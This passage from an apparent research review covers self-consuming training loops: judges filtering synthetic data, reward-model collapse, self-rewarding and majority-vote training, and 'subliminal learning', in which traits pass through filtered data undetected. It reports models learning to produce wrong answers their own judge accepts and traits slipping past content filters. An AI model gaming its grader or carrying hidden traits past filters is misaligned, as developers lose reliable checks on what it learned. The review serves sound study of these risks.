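They also prove a limit on how far such a loop can drift. Let λ be the number of curated examples per real example. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generator and the real data never exceeds

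−log(1 − λ · (K − 1)).

With K = 4, as on Midjourney, and λ = 0.2 (meaning a sixth of the training data is curated), the limit is −log(0.4), or about 0.92. By the same reasoning, no output can become more than 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as common as it is in the real data. A habit found in 10% of real examples could therefore reach at most 25%.

The guarantee applies only when curated data make up less than 1/K of the mix, where K is the number of candidates in each choice. For sixteen candidates, that is under 7%. This condition is probably much stricter than necessary. At λ = 0.5 it covers only choices between two candidates, but training stayed stable in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which kept one image in twenty.

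It is also possible to calculate where the loop settles. Suppose a habit appears in 10% of the real data and doubles an output's e^r. With a very large K, the long-run results are:

| Curated share of training data | Long-run share of outputs with the habit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% |

A modest amount of curated data causes little harm here, but adding a small amount of real data doesn't help much. Real data also limits how much bias selection can remove. If half of each round's training data is real and 10% of that real data shows a habit, at least 5% of the generator's outputs will still show it, even if the judge rejects every generated example of the habit.

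The theorems also hold when the fixed data come from the initial generator instead of from people. Such data keep the loop close to where it started, so they help preserve the generator's original biases.

### Convergence to the judge's centre

In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, the score is the only standard, so the theory can't show whether the loop gets closer to the truth. Yi and colleagues study a simpler model in which there is a true answer. It uses linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of inputs x:

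y = x · θ* + random noise.

Here θ* is the list of true coefficients, which nobody knows. The generator is an estimate of θ* based on a small set of real data. It produces synthetic examples, and the judge accepts an example if

|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r · ‖x‖ + σ_c.

The judge compares each example with its own coefficients θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the judge's bias. In this formula, r is the judge's tolerance, not a score, and a smaller r makes the judge more selective. The constant σ_c allows for noise. The model assumes that the judge's bias is at most r.

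The result is easier to see with a single number, a case Yi and colleagues treat in an appendix. Suppose a quantity has a true average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and a small real sample gives an estimated average of 9. The generator produces many values around 9, and the judge keeps those between 9 and 12, a range centred on 10.5. The average of the kept values becomes the next estimate.

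| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9.79 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 10.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 10.39 | 0.39 |
| Limit | 10.50 | 0.50 |

The first two rounds remove most of the error, but later rounds bring much of it back. The judge accepts the true value in every round, but the estimate still ends up wrong because the judge also accepts larger errors above the true value than below it.

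Yi and colleagues prove the same for regression: if the number of accepted examples keeps growing from round to round, the estimate converges to θ_c. Making the judge stricter changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. Even with a perfect judge, convergence takes several rounds. Without a judge, each round only adds random error to the estimate.

They describe a single round as trading variance for bias. Filtering reduces the random error that comes from having little real data, but it adds some of the judge's error. In the example, an estimate of exactly 10 would move to 10.23 after one round. So a judge that helps a developer who has little real data may harm one who has plenty.

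The range of accepted values must also have both an upper and a lower limit. If the judge rejects values for being too high but never for being too low, the estimate eventually falls below any given value. By analogy, a judge that penalises short answers but never long ones could make answers longer in every round.

In the regression model, the generator's initial bias eventually has no effect, because the judge has a preferred value for every coefficient. In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, the starting generator still determines the proportions among outputs that the judge scores equally. These results are compatible, because repeated selection replaces the generator's tendency with the judge's where the judge has a relevant preference and otherwise leaves the generator's tendency in place.

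### An experiment with handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues also tested their prediction on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on 500 of these images, and a second model, the judge, to tell real digits from generated ones using all 60,000 real images and as many synthetic ones. In each round they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the judge rated most likely to be real, and retrained the generator on them.

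Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing generated images with real ones, and a lower score means they are more alike. FID improved quickly for about 15 rounds and then levelled off. The best FID after 40 rounds was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for the same kind of generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without a judge, retraining severely degraded the images.

The judge was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so the experiment shows that filtering can pass on what the judge has learned. It leaves open whether a generator can improve when the judge has learned no more than the generator has. Judges trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse.

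Yi and colleagues think the gains stopped partly because the judge rejected forms of digits that were harder to generate, which left too many easy forms. They had set a quota for each digit to keep the easy digits from becoming overrepresented. Such quotas would help with the class imbalance in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but a developer can set them only for categories labelled in the data.

The negative evidence lower bound, another measure where lower is better, reflects how well a generator can reconstruct real test images pixel by pixel. In a run that used up to a million synthetic images per round, it improved for the first five to ten rounds and then got worse. The retrained generators still produced sharper digits, because the judge selected for a realistic look, so their appearance didn't reveal the decline.

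### Curators who want something else

The loops discussed so far have one judge with one set of preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a loop in which a fraction φ of the curators don't choose what users want. Wei and Zhang have in mind people hired by a competitor, but the mathematics applies equally to raters who simply value the wrong things.

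Let r be the score that reflects users' interests and s the score that the other curators follow. For a very large number of candidates, their model implies that in one round

change in the average of e^r = (1 − φ) · Var(e^r) / M + φ · Cov(e^r, e^s) / S,

where M and S are the averages of e^r and e^s before the round. The first term is never negative. The sign of the second depends on whether the other curators tend to favour the outputs that users value. If they do, or if their choices are unrelated to users' interests, the loop still moves in the users' favour. Careless raters therefore slow the loop down without misdirecting it, as long as their mistakes are random.

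If the covariance is negative, the guarantee fails, and the average may fluctuate or settle below its maximum. For example, suppose e^r is 2 for good answers and 1 for flattering ones, and a fifth of the curators give flattering answers ten times the weight of good ones. The loop settles at about 31% flattering answers. Without those curators, flattering answers would disappear.

Wei and Zhang also consider loops that include real data. When the covariance is negative, their lower bound on users' average reward drops below the level of the real data, so adding real data is not enough by itself to guarantee that level. A loop with real data may still do well.

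Curators can also influence models they have never used. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment in which one image generator supplied all the curated images used to train another. Both drifted towards warm colours. The drift began earlier when the supplier's own training data contained 60% curated images instead of 50%.

### When the judge changes too

These theories mostly assume a judge with fixed standards. In practice, developers retrain reward models on new outputs, and people's preferences may shift as they read more model-written text. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves convergence for noisy curators, and in one of its settings the rewards may change over time, though the loop need not cause those changes. Yi and colleagues list judges that evolve with the generator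 as an open problem.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users' preferences as moving a small step each round towards the average features of the generator's output. Common features then score higher because they are common, so a bias that the judge once ignored can start to raise an output's score. With no real data, the loop can end with the generator producing only one output, which users prefer to all others. This could be any output, depending on the initial conditions.

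Wei and colleagues describe this as lock-in of whichever output has an initial advantage, but their theorem applies only if that output already makes up more than three-quarters of what the generator produces and users' preferences are close to it. The theorem doesn't establish which output, if any, will dominate from a more even start.

They also prove that enough real data leads the loop to the same end state from any starting point. Their sufficient condition depends on τ, which sets how sharply users' choices follow their scores. At τ = 1, it allows less than 0.3% curated data. Their CIFAR-10 experiments were far outside this guarantee, with τ = 5 and 10% curated data, but the class shares still stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. Without real data, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds.

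However, these runs are weak evidence about changing preferences, because users moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output in each round, or at most 18% over the whole experiment. A fixed preference for airplanes would probably have produced much the same collapse, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues. Wei and colleagues did vary the speed of adaptation and found similar lock-in.

The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. When half the data was curated and the real half was spread evenly over the ten classes, four classes that Wei and colleagues wanted to protect each fell to between 6% and 8% of outputs. When the real data was weighted towards those classes, all four stayed above 8%, even with 67% curated data.

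Reward models can change more directly when developers retrain them on comparisons of the generator's latest outputs. This should help, because raters can mark down outputs that exploited the old model's mistakes. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can also entrench those mistakes. The generator moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and these outputs then dominate the reward model's new training data. Standard training doesn't account for how the generator's outputs affect future scores in this way.

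In a small simulation where true quality was known, the generator first approached the best output and then drifted away from it. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model could improve the outcome substantially. So retraining the reward model may correct its errors if it has the capacity to learn the correction.

The evidence from language models is thinner. Gauthier and colleagues ran 500 rounds of best-of-8 selection with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and added a correction for outputs that the reward model seemed to overrate. When an AI judge compared answers to 817 questions, the corrected model won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. Another version won 440 and lost 256, but it had the large advantage of consulting the source of the preference labels while selecting answers. Gauthier and colleagues call these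 experiments a proof of concept.

The judge changes most when it is the generator itself. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which a model scores each answer by the log of the probability it assigns to that answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They present this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

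The theorem doesn't support that reading. Fu and colleagues count a starting model as poor if it spreads its probability thinly over many answers, and they count the final model as a success if it is confident in its own most likely answer. The proof doesn't depend on whether that answer is true. In the ideal version of their update, each round raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them so they add up to 1. Suppose the power is 2, and a model asked about the largest rice producer assigns 60% to India and 40% to China. The probability of India rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

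## Experiments that select synthetic data and retrain a model

Retraining experiments can measure how a student's answers differ from its training data, which the selection formulas leave out. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments and also worked out how good a judge has to be.

### The breakdown point

Their theory covers tasks with two possible labels, such as sorting emails into spam and legitimate mail. The generator mislabels a share p of the examples. The judge keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the mislabelled ones, so the kept data contain correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p) · φ to p · ψ. The *breakdown point* p* is the error rate at which these two quantities are equal:

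(1 − p*) · φ = p* · ψ, which gives p* = φ / (φ + ψ) = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the student labels everything correctly if p is below p* and everything wrongly if p is above it.

A judge that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 1 / (1 + 0.3/0.9), or 75%, compared with 50% without a judge. If the generator is wrong 70% of the time, 1,000 examples include 300 correct labels and 700 wrong ones, of which the judge keeps 270 and 210. Only 56% of the kept labels are correct, but that is enough to train a perfect student. If the generator is wrong 80% of the time, the judge keeps 180 correct labels and 240 wrong ones, and the student learns the exact opposite of the truth.

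A student can learn perfectly from data that are 44% wrong because it learns one simple rule from all the examples, and random errors cancel out. The earlier formulas apply to a student that reproduces the mix of answers in its training data, errors included. A language model probably falls between the two.

A systematic bias doesn't cancel out in this way. Suppose a generator gives outdated figures for rice harvests, which make up 5% of its data, and is right about everything else. If the judge scores those figures as correct, the overall error rate is 5%, far below the breakdown point of any useful judge, but every kept example about rice harvests is wrong. The theorem uses only overall rates, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular kind of question.

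Real datasets are also finite. In simulations with a mediocre judge, Feng and colleagues trained a better student on about 10,000 selected examples than on larger selections. This fits Yi and colleagues' account, in which selection reduces variance but adds bias, since more data reduces only the variance.

### Eigenvalues and a judge with the answer key

In the first retraining experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer, the generator, on 200,000 solved examples to predict the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Ordinary software computes them easily, so every prediction has a known right answer. They counted a prediction as correct if its relative error was within a set tolerance.

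The first step was to measure how much good material the generator could produce. Beam search kept up to 50 promising candidates for each matrix. The table shows the generator's accuracy when it has a single candidate, when it chooses among 50 itself, and when the best of the 50 is used.

| Tolerance | Single candidate | Generator's choice of 50 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 90.4% |
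| 1% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 60.4% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 22.9% |

At the 1% tolerance, the candidates included a correct answer three times as often as the generator picked one. The generator picked the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability. This was no more accurate with 50 candidates than with one, so the generator's confidence did not help it find the correct answers.

The generator made one prediction for each of millions of new matrices. A perfect judge kept only the predictions within 1% of the truth, while noisier judges kept these and a fixed share of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of the kept examples. Without a judge, the new model was worse than the generator even when trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's own training set. With the perfect judge, accuracy nearly doubled.

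At the largest data size, students began to beat the generator when the judge's breakdown point was about 0.65, meaning the judge accepted a little over half of all wrong answers. This is better than the two-label theory implies. The theory predicts a threshold close to the generator's error rate, and Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to it, but the generator was right about 20% of the time, so its error rate was about 80%. A likely reason for the difference is that wrong eigenvalues vary so much that no single wrong answer was nearly as common as the correct one, even though, by my arithmetic from the same figures, only about a third of the kept answers were correct at that threshold.

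Each noisy judge in this experiment was equally likely to accept any wrong answer. The results therefore show that a judge that makes random errors can still be useful, but they don't show what happens when a judge consistently misses one kind of mistake.

### News summaries and a stronger judge that did not help

The second experiment used a language model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. This generator then wrote one summary for every article in the collection. Three judges each selected 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the results for training a new copy of Llama-2:

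- An oracle kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones, as measured by a score called Rouge-1.
- A fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the generator by the same measure, kept those it found most predictable.
- The generator kept those that it found most predictable itself.

Selection by the oracle worked best. A student trained on the oracle's top 12.5% even beat a model trained on the human summaries of all the articles. Surprisingly, selection by Llama-3 did about as well as random selection, while a student trained on summaries the generator selected from its own output beat the generator.

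Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 was a poor judge here because its judgments were less correlated with Llama-2's writing. In their theory, a judge's value depends on how the judge and the generator each relate to the truth and to each other, so a better writer need not be a better judge. They also suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn from. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either. It also tests a narrow form of judging, because Llama-3 was used to measure how predictable the summaries were, not to grade their quality.

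For this task, Feng and colleagues replaced "correct" and "wrong" with degrees of similarity to the human summary. Judges with a higher breakdown point (p*) did produce better students. A developer could estimate p* before training anything, though this requires reference answers for at least a sample of the data.

Feng and colleagues point to the articles to explain why Llama-2 could improve itself and the eigenvalue model could not. The eigenvalue model had to select from answers to the same question, whereas Llama-2 selected from pairs of articles and summaries. Seven-eighths of the articles were new to Llama-2, and they contained information that the generator had not written.

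This explanation limits what the result shows about a generator's errors. Each article had only one summary, so self-selection could drop a bad summary but never replace it with a better one. Selection therefore changed which articles the student trained on, much as confidence-based selection changed the mix of classes in the image experiments. Rouge-1 counts shared words, so a higher score doesn't show that the summaries became more factually accurate.

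### Why a model might judge better than it writes

In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed *self-rewarding language models*. A single model answers each prompt several times, grades its own answers and trains on the resulting preferences, and the new version repeats the process. The method therefore needs no new human judgments after the start.

The loop adds no outside information, so it is not obvious why this should work. The usual explanation is a *verification–generation gap*, meaning that a model can often recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a computational reason to expect this gap. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer to a prompt can require searching an enormous number of possibilities. A model may therefore assign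 the highest probability to an answer without being able to produce it on demand.

They call the training process *sharpening*, because it concentrates the model's probability on answers that were already probable. To test it, they had two small models, Phi-3.5-Mini and Mistral-7B, write 50 answers to each prompt. They kept the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, then fine-tuned each model on its own selected answers. After one round, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy was 19% higher on the competition problems of MATH and 12% higher on a set of logic puzzles, but only 2% higher on the school problems of GSM8K. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH was 9% higher, though results varied widely between runs. These are relative gains over the original model's standard answers.

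These results are also close to a best case. Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task on which best-of-50 selection had already looked promising, and they reported the best version saved during training. When they tried selection without retraining on a wider range of models, choosing from more candidates sometimes made the results worse. One cause was that a weak model's confidence was a poor indicator of answer quality. Another was that short answers tend to have higher probabilities, because every additional word lowers the total. On GSM8K, this led GPT-3.5 to favour answers that skipped the reasoning it needed.

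The gap depends on the task and on how the model scores its own answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. For the eigenvalue transformer, the model's own probabilities did not help at all. Sharpening amplifies whatever correlates with the model's confidence, including brevity and confident mistakes.

### Training on the majority answer

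A model can also judge itself by majority vote. It answers a problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* proposed a version of this in 2025 that was expected to help as long as the majority answer is more accurate than a single attempt.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a set of math problems in this way and compared it with a copy that learned from the true answers. Early in training, the voting model matched or outperformed the copy on three sets of competition problems. Then its answers kept growing more consistent with one another while their accuracy fell. Nearly every run eventually declined across a wide range of settings. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

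Their theory explains both halves of the curve. As in the loop that Fu and colleagues studied, the answer the model gives most often at the start comes to dominate, whether or not it is right. Training first removes scattered mistakes, which helps, and then reinforces the common ones.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model had favoured at the start. In the other three, the favoured answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. When they trained on six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously failed. Reinforcing wrong answers can apparently still improve skills that help on other problems, so an improvement on test problems doesn't show that the training data were correct.

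The measure of a model's confidence also affected how the model failed. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Selection created both biases, and each follows directly from the scoring rule.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme failure of majority voting. After 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to a question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, although its written reasoning contained the right answer both times. Because all its attempts agreed on 0, they received the maximum reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models trained on MATH.

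He and colleagues regard eventual collapse as inevitable, but *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that models that start out confident never collapse, even with much longer training. A model that avoids collapse can still be wrong, though, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when such training works as unsettled.

### Models that grade their own answers

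A self-rewarding model reads and grades its own answers, which gives it more information than a vote, but the results are similarly mixed. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), three rounds of training on the model's own grades achieved little, and its length-adjusted win rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01% over those rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had more success by having the model judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning. The model improved at both mathematics and judging from the first version to the fourth. Its initial training had included examples of judging, so the judge had some outside help at the start.

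Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested how accurate the self-judge needs to be. They ran three rounds of the 2024 method on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts about safety, using GPT-5 as the standard for both answers and grades. At the start, 89.9% of the model's answers and 84.8% of its grades met this standard. They then made the judge less accurate by reversing a random share of its correct grades.

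| Correct grades reversed | Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Approved answers after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 92.2% |
| 5% | 80.6% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| 15% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 80% | 17.0% | 11.6% |

Reversing one correct grade in ten was enough to turn a gain into a loss. The threshold differed for a smaller Llama model, so it is not a general rule.

With 15% of correct grades reversed, the self-judging model lost only about half a point in the first round, but another 12.8 points over the next two. In a control run, a model trained with a frozen copy of the judge lost 0.1 points over those two rounds. The reversed grades themselves did little harm in this case. Most of the loss occurred because training also made the model a worse judge, which then produced worse grades for the next round. Keeping the judge fixed avoids this feedback loop, although a fixed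 judge still has whatever biases it started with.

In a self-rewarding loop, the judge can also accept a growing share of answers without the answers becoming more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers had gone from 21% to 20%. The pattern was the same when the loop was extended to five rounds.

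The judge initially favored correct answers. It accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so 28% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 21% of all answers. A student that simply copied the accepted answers should have improved, but the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept. Zhou applied the original judge to the trained model's wrong answers on a smaller test set, and it accepted 89% of them, up from 65%. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before, so padding does not explain the increase.

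Zhou's control repeated the training with the true answers in place of the judge. The acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by three points, which is fairly clear evidence that the failure came from the judge's verdicts rather than from preference training in general.

The experiment kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason step by step, it was right on 76–88% of problems, and the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy shrank to about 9–13 percentage points because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. This suggests that self-judgment is most dangerous on problems near the limit of a model's ability, which are also the problems where developers most need new training data.

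### Experiments that measure a bias

Most of these experiments score accuracy on mathematics or similarity to a reference text, so they can't show how selection affects a particular social bias or sycophancy. Most also use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It is hard to find an experiment that filters synthetic text, retrains a language model on it and measures a specific social bias before and after. The closest ones measure the bias but don't filter the text.

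In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias in a loop of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them. In some runs it continued the first 30 tokens (words or word fragments) of real biographies, and in others it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real samples. After five rounds, they tested whether the model could identify people's professions from real biographies as accurately for men as for women.

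When the new biographies continued real ones, the typical gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. The model became much worse at recognising male nurses. Its accuracy for them was 9 points lower than for female nurses at the start and 43 points lower after five rounds. The typical gap stayed between 11 and 13 points for a control model trained only on the human biographies for the same number of rounds, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the rise.

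The gap grew less steadily than the headline figures suggest. When the model wrote from the three samples instead, the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. In a version that restarted from an earlier model each round, the gap reached 17.5 points in the first round and was 17.9 in the last, which looks more like a single jump than an increase that compounded each round.

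Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines noticeably. Their evidence for that order is mixed. In the first round, the gap widened while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. By the fifth round, MMLU accuracy had fallen from 42% to 32%, but it also fell to 35% in the control model, so most of that decline came from repeated training on biographies.

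None of their conditions used a filter, and they note that filtering could change the results substantially. The direction of the change is hard to guess. A judge that rewards predictable text might prefer stereotyped biographies and widen the gap, while one that checks facts against the original biography might narrow it. Adding a judge-selected condition and a randomly selected one to this design would test how a judge's selection affects the gap.

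Repeatedly training models on unfiltered model output doesn't always strengthen a bias. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned models on generated versions of tweets by US senators, and the generated tweets became more politically neutral. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded.

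The exceptions were not robust. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of it and almost disappeared when it had trained on 26. Sycophancy grew in one run. Five of ten repetitions from the same starting model reproduced that growth, but none did when Roe and colleagues also retrained the starting model. They counted only increases of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so they would have missed slow growth.

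Preference training, by contrast, amplified traits such as superstitious optimism across a wide range of settings, often while the answers remained coherent. In each round, Roe and colleagues trained the latest model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model, without any judge comparing their quality. Restarting from the original model each round almost eliminated the amplification.

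This procedure resembles a judge that always favours the newest model's style, so it shows how a consistent preference can amplify a trait that the same loop would not amplify otherwise. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for this effect, because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. However, they tested sycophancy only with ordinary fine-tuning, where nothing in the loop rewarded it.

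## Experiments on traits that pass through content filters and scores

In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, the training answers openly expressed the traits, so a suitable judge could have rejected those answers. In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a generator's trait even from data that have been filtered for that trait and show no sign of it.

### A preference carried by lists of numbers

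Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026. They instructed a generator to love an animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction, yet it often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

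Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, it appeared for only four animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 lists per animal. With training settings close to the original ones, the share of answers naming the cat rose from 9.5% to 39%, and the share naming the owl from 1.3% to 10.9%. The dolphin lists had no effect at any setting.

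An untrained model is a weak baseline for such figures, because fine-tuning on data from a generator with no preference can also shift how often a model names an animal (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). A student trained on that kind of data is a better control.

In the Price equation, this kind of transfer falls entirely under the learning term. No list of numbers expresses a love of owls more than any other, so selection can't favor that trait, and the preference appears only when the student trains.

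Cloud and colleagues concluded that the student and generator must share a base model for a trait to pass between them. They also proved that if the two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the generator's outputs moves the student's weights towards the generator's. The theorem doesn't directly explain the owl experiment, where the two models had identical weights and only the instruction differed.

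*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the instruction to love an animal acted much like such a vector, and the student learned a similar one from the lists. When the researchers removed the vector from the generator as it wrote, the lists transmitted almost none of the preference. The preference also failed to transfer for four animals whose vectors didn't change the model's stated favourite. Different models represent the same concept with different patterns, which would explain why a shared base model matters.

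The requirement is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) detected transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was usually much weaker than between matching models. When generator and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

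### What a filter removes and what remains

Filters stricter than a format check have also failed. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 whether each text referred to the animal, however subtly. They kept a text only if GPT-4.1 put the chance of a reference below one in 100 million.

In one task, a generator instructed to love lions continued lists of human names. The judge rejected over three-quarters of the lists that had passed the format check, leaving 5,590 of 24,857. Lionel and Leo, which had made up 7.9% and 6% of the entries, disappeared. The judge also removed Leon, Leonard and Samson, who kills a lion in the Bible, along with less obvious names such as Alison and Lyle. The filter therefore removed real traces of the trait, and probably some names unrelated to it.

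Students trained on the name lists that survived the filter acquired a strong preference for each of the nine animals tested. Training on lists of colours and minerals, computer code and news summaries also had this effect, but unevenly. A student trained on summaries by a generator that preferred whales named the whale almost every time, while summaries by a generator that preferred giraffes had no effect. Egan and colleagues did not compare these students with others trained on unfiltered data, so it's unclear how much the filter weakened the effect.

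Their mathematics task also discarded every solution with a wrong final answer. Some preference still came through, but only weakly unless the test questions also asked for step-by-step reasoning. An external verifier that checks only the final answer does not screen for traits unrelated to it.

A judge can miss a trait because no single item contains enough evidence of it. Suppose an ordinary generator writes the number 087 once in every 1,000 numbers, and an owl-loving one writes it twice. If each list has ten numbers, 087 appears in about 1% of the ordinary generator's lists and 2% of the owl-loving generator's. A judge who sees 087 in one list learns little about which generator wrote it. But in 10,000 lists from each generator, the number appears about 100 times in the ordinary generator's lists and 200 times in the other's, which is a clear difference.

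Tang and colleagues tested whether such frequencies can carry a preference. They recorded how often a biased generator began its lists with each number, then filled new lists with independent random draws at those frequencies. This removed any pattern linking a number to its neighbours or to the prompt. The new lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in the OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling numbers between lists removed most of the effect, so patterns within the lists probably matter more in those models.

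A filter that judges items one at a time can remove only what it detects in a single item. If a trait changes how often certain acceptable items occur, every item can pass and the dataset will still carry the trait. This fits the observation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually require tens of thousands of examples.

A filter can also miss traces that a reader could detect. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the generator answers ordinary questions in prose, and a judge removes answers that hint at the generator's preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading the filtered data, so a better judge might have caught those traces.

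Egan and colleagues looked for the trait in the students instead of the texts. They trained a separate student on each of several datasets from the same generator, then searched for a change in the weights that all the students shared. Removing this change suppressed the animal preference with little loss of performance, and exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method can find a trait that no one has named in advance, but it depends on the generator expressing the trait consistently across tasks. They tested it on only one base model.

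### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and has no such limit.

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate ranks, weakened at high ones and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The preference for cats peaked at 39% with rank 8 and fell to 1.4% with rank 128. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

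In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. With 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

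When Feng, Springer and colleagues increased the dataset to 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues independently found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA makes it appear with far less data. A developer with a very large synthetic dataset can't count on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

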